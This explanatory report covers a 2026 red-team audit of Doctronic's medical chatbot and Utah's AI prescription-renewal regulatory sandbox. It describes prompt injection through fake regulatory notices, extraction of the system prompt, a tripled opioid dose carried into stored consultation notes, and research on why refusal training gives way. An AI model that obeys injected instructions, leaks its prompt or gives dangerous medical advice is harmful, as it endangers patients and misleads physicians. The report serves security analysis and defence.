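# Can prompting rewrite a language model's safety guardrails, and does a sandboxed deployment change the risk?

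## What are guardrails, prompt-based attacks and sandboxes?

In March 2026 the London security firm Mindgard reported that its researchers had used only typed messages to get a public medical chatbot to give dangerous advice. The chatbot's maker, the New York company Doctronic, also runs a system that renews prescriptions for patients in Utah. Its co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, responded that the Utah system is "structurally different from what was tested", as MedCity News reported in *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026). The dispute raises the questions of whether messages alone can rewrite a language model's safety guardrails, and whether running the system that handles real prescriptions separately, inside what the state calls a sandbox, lowers the risk.

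"Guardrail" is a loose term for anything a developer or operator puts in place to keep a chatbot from harmful or forbidden behaviour: refusals trained into the model, written instructions, filters, and checks in ordinary software. A clever message can affect some of these but not others, so it helps to look at each part of a chatbot product separately.

### The layers of a chatbot product

Suppose a patient takes 10 mg a day of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure medicine, and is running out. She asks a chatbot to renew the prescription, which is a proper request. Now suppose she instead asks for 40 mg a day and falsely says that her doctor has agreed.

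The product runs on a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. The developer then trains the model further to answer helpfully and to decline certain requests. These trained refusals are the innermost guardrail. They are weak against the lisinopril request because they work best on requests that are recognisably dangerous, and 40 mg of lisinopril is an ordinary dose for many people. The model may well reply that a change of dose needs a doctor, but it is not guaranteed to, and it has no information about this patient's prescription unless another part of the product supplies it.

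The operator, the company that builds a service on the model, adds a system prompt, which contains instructions that the product places before the user's first message. For a renewal service, the system prompt might tell the model to renew only at the existing dose and to send every request for a change to a physician. Those instructions cover the patient's request, and a model will usually follow them. But the model processes the system prompt as text, just as it processes what the patient types. The system prompt is also not reliably secret. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told MedCity News that researchers can typically extract a chatbot's system prompt by talking with it.

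The conversation comes next. For each reply, the product gives the model the whole session so far: the system prompt, the patient's messages, the model's earlier answers, and any material the patient has uploaded or the software has fetched, such as a photograph of a pill bottle or a pharmacy record. The false claim about the doctor enters through the conversation, which is not a guardrail, and ends up in the same stretch of text as the instruction it is meant to defeat. Garraghan attributed this weakness to the models themselves, which he said cannot inherently distinguish data from control instructions. Doctronic's executives agreed that the problem is common to language models in general.

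Many products put filters around the model. An input filter checks the user's message before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the reply before it reaches the user. Some filters match forbidden words, while others are AI models. Doctronic adds an AI layer it calls a "guardian", which monitors conversations in real time for risky behaviour or medical emergencies and can intervene. A separate filter helps because a message that fools the main model will not necessarily fool the filter. But an AI filter also works from text, and one looking for dangerous content would have little reason to flag a calm request for a common dose of a common drug. It would need to compare the request with the patient's actual prescription to detect her lie.

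The last layer is the software that carries out actions. A language model only produces text, so an ordinary program has to take the drug, dose and quantity from the model's output and send the order to the pharmacy. The operator can put a fixed check in that program, a rule that the model's text cannot alter. For example, if the order is for 40 mg but the prescription on record is for 10 mg, the program does not send the order, whatever was said in the conversation. Pavelle made this argument for the Utah system, telling MedCity News that a researcher might get the chatbot to say that it will prescribe something, "but it's not actually doing it".

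He is right about the engineering of fixed checks, with two limits. First, a check is only as good as the figure it compares against. If the 10 mg comes from a pharmacy database, the patient cannot alter it by chatting, but if it comes from a photograph she supplied or a summary the model wrote, deception can corrupt it. Second, many reasons for refusing a renewal are not in any database. Lisinopril can injure a foetus and, in rare cases, causes dangerous swelling of the face and throat. A renewal service learns of a new pregnancy or a swollen lip mainly from what the patient reports, and the model interprets her answers. If the model wrongly concludes that all is well, the order still passes the check because the drug and dose match the record.

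So the fixed check is the layer to rely on for the quadrupled dose. If a renewal is at the correct dose but has become medically wrong, only the layers that interpret language, or a physician or pharmacist who looks at the order, can catch it.

Utah's regulators make a similar distinction. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the pilot's "guardrails" substantially limit the likelihood of harm "to typical users", and separately mentions "hard stops" that prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. A person who sets out to deceive the system is not a typical user, so the claim about guardrails does not cover them.

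### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a prompt-based attack, someone tries to make a model break its rules through the text it reads, without access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or the surrounding code. Most discussions of these attacks use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", often interchangeably.

A jailbreak is a prompt-based attack in which the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer or operator has trained or told it to refuse. If the lisinopril patient talks the chatbot into endorsing 40 mg against its instructions, she has jailbroken it, even if no pharmacy receives an order.

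Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly treats as instructions from its operator. In the direct form, the user types a chat message disguised as a new rule from the company, and the model acts on it. In the indirect form, the text is inside material that the model processes, such as a document, a medical record or an incoming message. For example, our patient might upload a letter from a clinic without knowing that somebody has hidden a line in it meant for the AI. SC Media notes that in many cases the malicious input is invisible to a human reader but still affects the model's response.

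Sources disagree on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit whose lists of software risks many security teams use, calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection" in its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025). According to SC Media, OWASP described prompt injection narrowly in 2023, in terms closely tied to jailbreaks, but by 2025 it had widened the description and separated direct from indirect techniques. In *Prompt injection 101*, the security group Blue41 describes jailbreaking as the goal of getting round a model's built-in safety features, and prompt injection as a method that can serve that goal or others, such as leaking confidential data.

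Blue41's version is more useful for a medical product because it allows for attacks that are jailbreaks but not injections, or the reverse. A user who gets past a model's guardrails through role-play or persistence, without pretending to be the operator, has carried out a jailbreak without injection in the sense given above. A hidden line in a clinic letter that makes the model pass on a patient's records is an injection but not a jailbreak, because nobody has asked the model for forbidden content. Mindgard's attack on the public chatbot was both, since it used direct injection to achieve a jailbreak. As Axios reported in *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, Mindgard's researchers fed the chatbot fake regulatory updates, and the chatbot treated this user text as a correction to what it was supposed to know and do.

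Indirect injection can also harm a patient who did nothing unusual, whereas someone who jailbreaks a chatbot in her own session mostly gets the text she wanted.

According to OWASP, the remedies also differ. Developers can mitigate prompt injection with safeguards in the system prompt and input handling, but effectively preventing jailbreaking requires ongoing updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. A fixed check on actions differs from both remedies because it limits what bad text can trigger without preventing the model from producing it.

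### Two meanings of "sandbox"

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment. A program inside it can reach outside files, networks or systems only through openings that the builder has left. A company testing a prescription-renewal chatbot might give it invented patients and a dummy pharmacy with no connection to a real one. An attacker who defeated every guardrail could then order 40 mg of lisinopril, but only for an invented patient, and no real pharmacy would fill the order.

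A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a government waives or relaxes certain rules for a company, for a limited time and under supervision, so that both can see how a new product behaves in use. It does not by itself isolate the software. In Utah, the waiver gives attackers a possible target by allowing an AI to authorise prescriptions, which it could not otherwise do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft", lets Doctronic's AI "authorize the renewal of a Utah resident's verified prescription" to a licensed pharmacist at a real pharmacy, and the state's licensing division promises not to take enforcement action over it.

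Accounts of the Utah case use "sandbox" in the legal sense. Axios reported that Mindgard had tested the public chatbot, "while Utah operates the tool inside a state regulatory sandbox". The Utah Department of Commerce, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), placed the pilot within the state's "regulatory sandbox framework", and the law firm Hooper Lundy used the term similarly in *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. These descriptions are accurate, but Axios offered the phrase as a qualification, under the words "Yes, but", directly after a list of things the researchers had made the chatbot do. A reader who knows sandboxes from computing could easily take it to mean that the prescribing software is isolated. The department's later letter to the state medical board, *DOPL and OAIP Response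 to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), could be misread the same way, because it describes the programme as a way to test AI "in a controlled environment". The controls it lists are physician review, limits on scope and rules for escalating cases to a human, which may be good controls but do not isolate the software.

*Utah Looks to AI to Make Prescription Renewals More Efficient*, a Government Technology article, shows how easily different meanings of "sandbox" can be confused. It discusses Utah's programme, which gives private companies relief from rules that would otherwise apply to them, alongside sandboxes where public employees try out tools. In Arizona's "sandbox environments", state agencies experiment with AI alongside vendors, and about 20 percent of New Jersey's state workers were using that state's sandbox in autumn 2025.

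A deployment can have either kind of sandbox, both or neither. A hospital that tests a chatbot on made-up records, on a machine cut off from its network, has a technical sandbox and needs no waiver. A company with a waiver and a live link to pharmacies has only a regulatory sandbox. It would have both if the state made isolation a condition of the waiver, for instance by requiring the model to run where it can communicate only through a narrow, checked channel to the pharmacy. An ordinary commercial chatbot that operates under ordinary law with open connections to other systems has neither. The Doctronic agreement contains some technical terms, including a duty to keep data systems used for testing separate from those in live use. This is a sensible precaution, but the live system remains connected to everything it needs to renew a prescription.

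### Utah's 2024 law and its AI office

The legal basis for the pilot is S.B. 149, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), which took effect on May 1, 2024. The law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce and required it to run a "learning laboratory", a programme for studying the risks and benefits of AI technologies and recommending legislation. The word "sandbox" does not appear in the law. The office opened in July 2024.

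Its main tool is the regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract between a company, the office and the state agencies that enforce the relevant rules. To qualify, a company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test responsibly, that the product offers consumers potentially substantial benefits that may outweigh the risks, and that it has a plan for monitoring those risks. The agreement must set limits on use, such as the number and type of users, and name the safeguards and the relief granted. Relief can mean reduced fines or time to correct a violation before any penalty. Every rule that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify still applies. The office can remove a company at any time and for any reason, and participation is not a state endorsement. The 2024 law capped an agreement at 12 months, with one possible 12-month extension.

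The office signed its first agreement in December 2024 with ElizaChat, which makes a mental-wellness app for teenage students. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the company had 30 days to fix the problem if the app entered conversations that only a licensed therapist may hold. An agreement with Dentacor on AI in dental care followed in 2025, and the state announced its agreement with Doctronic on January 6, 2026.

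The Utah Legislature soon revised the scheme. Its *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in effect since May 6, 2026, define a mitigation agreement more plainly, as one that lets a company deploy AI despite a law or rule that might prevent it. They allow two extensions instead of one and require the office to audit participants regularly, which the 2024 law did not. They also drop the requirement that the office write rules setting cybersecurity criteria for participants, and they repeal the section that let it impose extra cybersecurity audits on higher-risk technologies and required companies to report incidents of consumer harm immediately. An individual agreement can still impose such duties. Neither version of the law requires a company to isolate its software or test it against prompt-based attacks, so any such protection has to come from the particular agreement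 and from how the company has built its system.

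## What did researchers get Doctronic's public chatbot to do?

Doctronic's public chatbot is a general medical service that discusses symptoms, explains test results and can refer a user to one of the company's physicians for a video visit. Mindgard began testing it on January 9, 2026, and found the flaws the same day. Most of the public evidence comes from Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, a blog post the firm published on March 3.

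The researchers used accounts they had created for the tests and attacked the chatbot only by typing to it, as any user could. They did not request prescriptions or try to obtain medicines, open real patients' records or interfere with real consultations. No pharmacy filled a prescription as a result of the tests.

The chatbot disclosed its instructions and then accepted invented official notices as true. Mindgard says it extracted about sixty pages of instructions, comprising nine system prompts: one for a "care coordinator" that directs the user and eight for the specialist "experts" it can call on. The prompts included an instruction never to reveal them, so one written guardrail had failed before any medical question came up. A leaked system prompt shows an attacker which behaviours the operator was worried about, although the leak itself does not injure a patient.

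### Vaccines, OxyContin and methamphetamine

The chatbot accepted a false claim that COVID-19 vaccines had been suspended and spread conspiracy theories about them. It also recommended methamphetamine as a treatment for social withdrawal and gave instructions for making it. Mindgard withheld the details and said it lacked the expertise to judge whether the chemistry was right. The audit therefore shows that the guardrail against giving such instructions failed, but not whether the instructions were usable.

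Third, the researchers got the chatbot to treat 30 mg of OxyContin every 12 hours as the standard dose, which Axios described as triple the typical level for most adults. OxyContin is a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone. Opioids slow breathing, so too high a dose can kill someone who is not used to them.

The researchers invented a patient with chronic back pain and no existing prescription, and the chatbot recommended the tripled dose as his starting dose. Press accounts implied that he already had one. Axios wrote that the researchers had tripled "a patient's prescribed pain medication dosage", and SC Media's *Healthcare AI vulnerable to prompt injection, security experts warn* described an AI tricked into "altering a prescription". The difference matters for the Utah dispute because the pilot system is only supposed to renew existing prescriptions.

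The vaccine and methamphetamine answers reached only the people who sought them. Mindgard suggests such answers could do wider harm because a user might reinforce their own false belief by talking to the chatbot, or might prepare a conversation for someone else in the household who doesn't know about the tampering. The second is more worrying, though it requires access to a device or account the victim uses.

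Doctronic's filter blocked some harmful conversations, but the user could reopen a blocked conversation through an ordinary feature of the site and continue it. Mindgard called this a "UX glitch" (a fault in the interface design) and not exactly an AI vulnerability. It is probably the easiest of the flaws to repair, since a fixed check could keep a blocked conversation closed.

Mindgard does not say how many attempts it made or how many failed, so the attack's success rate is unknown. An attack that works once may not work again, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. Success on three unrelated subjects suggests that the result was more than a fluke, and Aaron Portnoy, the firm's chief product officer, told Axios that the targets were "some of the easiest things that I've broken in my entire career".

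Even a low success rate would be enough for a user who can retry without limit, but comparing Doctronic with other chatbots requires knowing the rate. Mindgard says that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude would provide the methamphetamine advice less readily. That may well be true, but Mindgard reports no tests of them and doesn't name the model behind Doctronic's chatbot. According to MedCity News, the chatbot gave the researchers a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, so the model may not have been among the newest even in January 2026.

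### The false dose in the consultation note

The finding that matters most for patients is that, in Mindgard's test, the chatbot wrote a consultation note recommending that the invented patient start on 30 mg of OxyContin every 12 hours. The chatbot writes this kind of note when a user asks to see a physician, and Doctronic sends it to the physician before the visit. The note summarizes the case in a standard clinical format called SOAP (subjective, objective, assessment and plan), and the OxyContin recommendation appeared in the plan.

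A patient who demands three times the usual dose of an opioid invites suspicion, but here the dose appeared as the AI's own recommendation in a professional-looking document, with no sign of the patient's involvement. The physician might also have little time to check, because doctors are available within 10 to 15 minutes of booking, according to the instructions that Mindgard extracted.

Mindgard did not test whether a physician would have followed the note. Its post describes the document as the one a clinician receives, but reports no consultation or physician's reaction. There is also reason to doubt that this dose would have been prescribed, since OxyContin is notorious and a high starting dose ought to stand out. Pavelle told Axios that a licensed physician reviews every prescription nationwide, and that the company excludes controlled substances (drugs legally restricted because people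 may abuse them) from all its programmes "regardless of what appears in a conversation or generated note".

If he is right, even a careless physician could not have prescribed the OxyContin through Doctronic. Mindgard anticipates this objection and says the same method would work with any medication. That is plausible, because nothing about the method seems to depend on the drug. But OxyContin is the only medicine for which the post shows a false dose reaching a note. A subtly wrong dose of an ordinary medicine that Doctronic's physicians do prescribe would have been a better test of the danger.

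Some evidence suggests that physicians are poor at spotting manipulated AI advice. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 225 physicians assessed written neurocritical-care cases with AI advice. When the researchers had deliberately steered the advice towards a harmful choice, the physicians chose harmfully in 49.4 percent of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0 percent when the advice was sound. Only 2 of the 225 detected the manipulation. Written cases about critically ill patients differ from a video visit about back pain, and a physician who can question the patient has more chances to notice a problem. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a physician's review will almost certainly catch harmful advice.

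Doctronic advertises that its treatment plans match those of clinicians 99.2 percent of the time, which may make the problem worse. Mindgard argues that a physician who believes this will be slower to doubt a note. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) traces the figure to a clinical study in which the leading diagnosis matched in 81 percent of cases. Neither figure measures how reliable a note is after someone has deceived the chatbot.

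### What carried over and what did not

According to Mindgard, the false dose also carried over into new conversations. Doctronic stores the consultation note and, when the user starts a new chat, adds it to the end of the system prompt as medical history. The model then receives the false dose alongside its operator's instructions, without the user having to repeat the attack. The attack starts as direct prompt injection but then resembles indirect prompt injection, because the misleading text comes from a stored record.

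In the same post, Mindgard says that it did not alter or damage the chatbot's knowledge base, and that the system is "stateless", retaining nothing between interactions. "Stateless" fits the model alone, which has no memory of its own, but Mindgard's own evidence shows that it is wrong for the whole product. The researchers changed a stored note belonging to one user, and the product then gave that note back to the model. They did not retrain the model or change any reference material that other users rely on, so a stranger who opened the chatbot the next day would have met the ordinary version.

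Pavelle's account has a similar gap. He told MedCity News that Mindgard had produced unsafe text "during a single session" and that the text did not change how the system works for other users. Mindgard's findings support his claim about other users but contradict his claim about a single session, and the article includes no response from him about the stored note. SC Media's summary of a report in The Register also treated the effect as temporary except for the notes.

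Nobody outside Mindgard appears to have confirmed the carry-over. The evidence seems to be the chatbot's own recital of its instructions in a later chat, and models do not always recite accurately. But a specific wrong dose is unlikely to appear in a new conversation by chance, and the feature fits how Doctronic presents its product. CMS's *Doctronic*, a listing on the website of the US agency that runs Medicare, describes an app that gathers a patient's scattered medical records into one that "travels with you" and is available to a Doctronic physician at the visit. Those records differ from consultation notes, but both are meant to spare patients from repeating their history.

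A clinical format may also make a model more likely to accept false information. In a *Lancet Digital Health* study of 20 models, the models accepted invented information in about 32 percent of cases overall, but in nearly 47 percent when it appeared in a realistic hospital note, the Croatian outlet N1 reported in *Lažne medicinske bilješke lako prevarile AI sustave*. The study may not have included Doctronic's chatbot. If the chatbot behaves like those models, a false dose may be harder to correct once it is in a SOAP note than when a user first types it.

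A corrupted note mainly puts at risk the account holder, anyone who shares the account, and a physician who relies on the note. A patient who had done nothing unusual would see the false dose only if someone else had tampered with the account first.

### Disclosure and the company's reply

Mindgard first contacted Doctronic on January 23, two weeks after finding the flaws. It filed a support ticket asking how to report them and followed up by email. A support employee replied the same day, asking for more information so that the right team could see it. Mindgard sent a PDF describing the vulnerabilities, and the employee said the company's internal team now had it.

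Two days later Mindgard received an automated message that Doctronic had closed the support request. Mindgard replied on January 27 that the problem remained and that it intended to publish. On January 29 Doctronic closed the request again with another automated message. Mindgard's timeline lists nothing further from either company until the post appeared on March 3.

Axios reported that the first automated message described the issue as "resolved", but Mindgard's timeline uses the word "closed". A company that calls a flaw resolved is claiming to have fixed it, whereas support software may close a ticket simply because an employee has passed the matter on. The timeline shows that Doctronic received the report and acknowledged it promptly, but not that anyone responsible for security ever discussed the findings with Mindgard.

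Mindgard's rules are inconsistent about whether 39 days was long enough to wait. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, as it stood in April 2026, sets a 90-day deadline in one passage and promises publication 30 days after the initial report in another. It also lets the firm change the timetable at its sole discretion. The policy allows extra time for companies that can show progress on a repair, but Mindgard's timeline records no request for an extension.

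Doctronic first replied publicly through Axios, where Pavelle said that the company takes security research seriously, welcomes responsible disclosure and carries out "ongoing adversarial testing". He and his co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, were more dismissive when they later told MedCity News that Mindgard had uncovered no new risks and had not tested the system that Utah uses. Garraghan answered that his firm could not confirm or rule out that Doctronic was running a separate version. The audit is evidence about the public chatbot, and whether Utah's pilot system shares its weaknesses depends on how Doctronic built it.

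Both companies had a commercial interest in how people read the findings. Mindgard sells tools and testing for AI vulnerabilities, so a dramatic attack on a medical start-up's chatbot also advertises its services. Doctronic sells the product and had investors to reassure. EMARKETER's *'AI doctor' platform raises $40M, faces safety concerns* reported that the company had raised a $40 million Series B, its third funding round in a year. MedCity News pointed out that the physicians who review the pilot's renewals are also Doctronic employees.

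These interests matter more to the interpretation than to the basic facts. Pavelle accepted that Mindgard had "demonstrated that a chatbot can be prompted to generate unsafe text", but he disputed whether unsafe text could lead to an unsafe prescription.

### Has anyone fixed or retested the chatbot?

There appears to be no public record of a repair or a retest. When Mindgard published, its researchers told Axios that the flaws persisted, but their timeline lists no second round of testing, so it is unclear when they had last checked. In his two public replies, Pavelle did not claim that Doctronic had changed the chatbot. He mentioned the company's own adversarial testing but gave no results.

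The Otago Daily Times' *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise* reported on Mindgard's test of Heidi, an AI tool that writes clinical notes for doctors and other front-line staff in New Zealand's emergency departments. Heidi's head of security, Seb Welsh, made much the same argument as Pavelle, calling the behaviour a known property of language models and Mindgard's post "an overclaim". But he also said that the company had identified the problem and prepared fixes before Mindgard contacted it. Outsiders can test that claim, whereas Doctronic has not made a comparable one that they could test.

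A claimed repair would still need checking. Under Mindgard's policy, a company can address an AI flaw without retraining the model, for instance with better filters or a stronger system prompt, but Mindgard may not count a change that a simple rewording defeats. To fix the carry-over, Doctronic would also have to deal with any false notes already in storage, since a repaired chatbot might keep reading them.

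Utah officials have not publicly provided the missing information. After most members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot to be suspended, the Utah Department of Commerce defended its safeguards at some length in an April 21 letter, but mentioned neither Mindgard's audit nor any retest. The state's AI office told MedCity News that independent red teaming, in which outsiders imitate an attacker, is "valuable as these systems mature". By June, the office was telling Reason that it was "exploring the role of third-party auditors" to help develop a standard auditing process.

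## What does a prompt change, and why can it override a guardrail?

A user's prompt changes the conversation and nothing else. That can be enough to override a guardrail for the rest of the session, but it does not rewrite the guardrail. A language model assigns a probability to each possible reply, and the reply on the user's screen is a draw from this distribution:

P(reply | system prompt, conversation; weights)

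The vertical bar means "given". The developer set the weights during training, the operator stores the system prompt, and the user can only add to the conversation.

One patient has a prescription for 10 mg of lisinopril and wants 40 mg. When her session starts, a reply endorsing 40 mg may be very improbable, because the system prompt forbids dose changes. After she types a convincing false story, the same reply may be probable. The instruction is still there, word for word, in the text the model processes, but it no longer makes that reply improbable. Another patient who opens the chatbot at that moment gets the same weights and system prompt but an empty conversation, so her story has no effect on the replies he gets.

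Mindgard used stronger language. Under the heading "Breaking the Rules by Rewriting Them", its post describes appending instructions to the system prompt. But the researchers typed their instructions into the conversation, and the chatbot then behaved as if they were part of the system prompt. Nothing in their account suggests that they edited the system prompt stored on Doctronic's servers. "Overriding" is a better word, with the partial exception of the consultation note that Doctronic's own software later added to the system prompt.

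Pavelle told MedCity News that it is "absolutely impossible for the chatbot to change the rest of the code". He was talking about the Utah system, but the same is true of any chatbot whose operator has not given it a tool for editing files. (Coding assistants do have such tools, so this depends on what the operator has connected.)

An override that lasts for one session can still cause harm after the session ends, for example if a physician has already received a false summary.

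### How a change can last

Users can make a lasting change only through what the product saves. Many chatbots store facts or preferences from one session and insert them into later ones, as Doctronic does with consultation notes. The saved text changes what the model reads at the start of each new session, but the model's weights stay the same. Such a change normally affects one account, and deleting the saved text undoes it.

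The operator can change the chatbot for everyone by editing the system prompt, and the edit applies to every new session at once. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), which examines the use of written instructions to control AI, describes system-level instructions as constraints and preferences meant to persist across interactions.

Two incidents in 2025 involving Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, illustrate this. In May, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's system prompt to direct a particular response on a political topic. The company promised tighter checks and began publishing the prompts. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, some of them praising Hitler. xAI said the cause was an update to the software around the underlying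 language model, not the model itself, and that the update had given Grok unsuitable instructions for 16 hours.

In both cases, a few lines of text changed what a very large number of people saw without any retraining, and xAI could reverse the change by removing the lines. But the lines came from inside xAI's systems, and a user could not have added them by typing to Grok. An outsider would have to break into the operator's computers, an ordinary intrusion that calls for the usual defences, such as access controls and a second person's approval of each edit.

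Further training, unlike prompting, changes a model's weights. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to remove its safety guardrails because they needed a model that would write attacks without refusing. A prompt can't permanently restore that model's refusals or permanently remove an ordinary model's. A chatbot user's messages could affect the weights only if the developer later chose to train on logged conversations.

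### Instructions and data in one stream

Conventional software can keep a user's text from acting as a command, but a chatbot cannot. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains the difference by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack.

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a pharmacy's website asks for a surname and pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, and perhaps copy or delete every record. This is called SQL injection. Programmers prevent it by sending the database the command first, with a marked slot for the surname, and then sending the surname separately. The database treats whatever arrives in the slot as a value to look up, never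 as part of the command.

A language model has no such slot. It predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whatever its source. Developers can mark some text as data, train the model to give it less weight, or try to detect attacks. These measures help, but in David C's view they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently have one. He thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers can fix SQL injection.

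He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a user with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. He advises assuming that the trick will sometimes work and limiting the result with safeguards that do not rely on a language model. He also endorses the rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Our patient cannot order her own lisinopril, so under this rule a model that has read her messages should not be able to order it either, and the authority has to come from a check elsewhere.

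Instructions are hard to distinguish from data, even in principle, because the distinction depends on context. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives an example in which a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside an organisation, and the model then receives an email. Depending on the context, the same email can be plain information or imply an order to share the details. This problem arises constantly in medical text. A renewal service needs to take into account a genuine clinic letter that tells a patient to take 40 mg from now on, so its operator cannot have the model disregard everything phrased as an instruction.

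Products label each stretch of text by source, such as the system, the user or an outside tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, investigated how much these labels affect a model's internal activity. They put passages of ordinary web text under five different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from that activity. Because each passage appeared under all five labels, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label.

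The researchers then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening that included passages of the model's own reasoning, and found that the style of the text mattered far more than its label. On average, the classifier gave those passages an 85 percent probability of being the model's reasoning when the labels were correct, 83 percent when there were no labels, and 85 percent when the entire conversation was labelled as user text.

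This also affected what models did. Text that imitated a model's reasoning got it to comply with harmful requests in 61 percent of cases. When the researchers reworded the text to keep the argument but remove the style, the figure fell to 10 percent. The gardening experiment used one small open model, though Ye and colleagues found similar patterns in others. They did not test invented medical bulletins, so it is a guess that Mindgard's fake notices worked in the same way, but a reasonable one, because tone and claims of authority do sway models. Six leading models tested in 2025 followed constraints framed in terms of authority, expertise or consensus more reliably than they followed the rule that system messages outrank user messages.

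### Where refusal training gives way

A user's text can compete with the operator's because both reach the model in a single stream. This does not explain why the user's text sometimes overrides the operator's even though developers train models to refuse.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, and offered two early explanations for why a prompt can override a guardrail. First, developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these two aims conflict. Second, refusal training covers a narrower range of text than the model's general training, so the model may be able to process a request in an unusual form that its refusal training didn't cover.

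Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but developers still have to balance helpfulness against refusal. Guo and colleagues measured this trade-off while training GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to resist conflicting instructions. When the training penalised needless refusals, the model followed the higher-ranking instruction in 94.1 percent of tests and scored 77.3 percent for helpfulness in sensitive conversations. Without that penalty, it followed the higher-ranking instruction slightly more often, in 95.7 percent of tests, but its helpfulness score dropped to 61.3 percent. Similarly, a medical chatbot that refused to discuss any dose would be very hard to trick into recommending a wrong one, but it couldn't help people who needed dosing information.

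Refusal training may also have been shallow in a more literal sense. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) compared Llama 2 and Gemma models before and after safety training and found that the training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. A model that began with a refusal generally kept refusing, but if it got past the opening without one, the rest of the reply was much closer to what it would have written before safety training. Training on examples in which a reply begins with harmful content and then turns into a refusal reduced this weakness, so it is not a permanent property of language models.

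The last reason applies most directly to Mindgard's attack. The researchers invented guidance and dated it after June 2024, which the chatbot had given as its knowledge cutoff. A model has some defence against a false claim about 2022, since the claim may contradict what it learned in training. But it has learned nothing about events after its cutoff that could contradict a false claim about them. Garraghan told MedCity News that the chatbot accepted the guidance because language models are designed to be helpful and cannot truly verify information.

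The product needs to check claims about recent events in a source that the user cannot edit. Rejecting them all would create a different danger, because regulators do withdraw drugs and revise doses. Our patient's statement that her doctor agreed to 40 mg needs the same kind of check.

### A theorem about long enough prompts

Better training might reduce all of these weaknesses, but Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that one will remain. They prove that, under certain assumptions, if training makes an unwanted behaviour rare but does not eliminate it, there is a prompt that brings it out.

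Their proof treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the bad source's share before any prompt. Every sentence has a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

Almost any model can be split this way mathematically, so the theorem's real restrictions are its other assumptions. The share α must be greater than zero. The bad source's average score must be no higher than some negative number γ, whatever prompt comes before it. The two sources must also remain distinguishable. When sentences are drawn from P₋, the logarithm of the ratio of each new sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ must on average exceed a fixed amount β.

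Given all this, for any small number ε there is a prompt that pushes the model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs to be no longer than

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences. The mechanism is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating odds on evidence. A prompt made of sentences typical of the bad source is evidence that the text comes from that source, and the model's next sentence shifts accordingly. Each sentence multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by a factor of about e^β.

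Suppose the odds of the unwanted behaviour start at 1 to 10,000 and each sentence of the prompt triples them. After four sentences the odds are 81 to 10,000, which is still below 1 percent. After eight they are 6,561 to 10,000, and after nine they are 19,683 to 10,000, which means the behaviour happens about two times in three.

The odds of the behaviour grow exponentially as the attacker adds sentences, so making it much rarer at the start gives little protection. If better training cut the odds in ordinary use a hundredfold, to 1 in a million, the attacker would need 13 sentences instead of nine to make the behaviour more likely than not.

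Wolf and colleagues estimated rates much higher than tripling for Llama 2, Meta's family of openly available models. Their values of β ranged from 5 to 20, so one sentence multiplied the odds by between about 150 and several hundred million. The starting odds were also far lower than in the example. In a test on Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model, the unwanted behaviour became dominant after roughly three sentences. The behaviours were fairly mild, such as disagreeableness, and because the researchers could not isolate the real P₋, they substituted a copy of the model that they had trained to behave badly.

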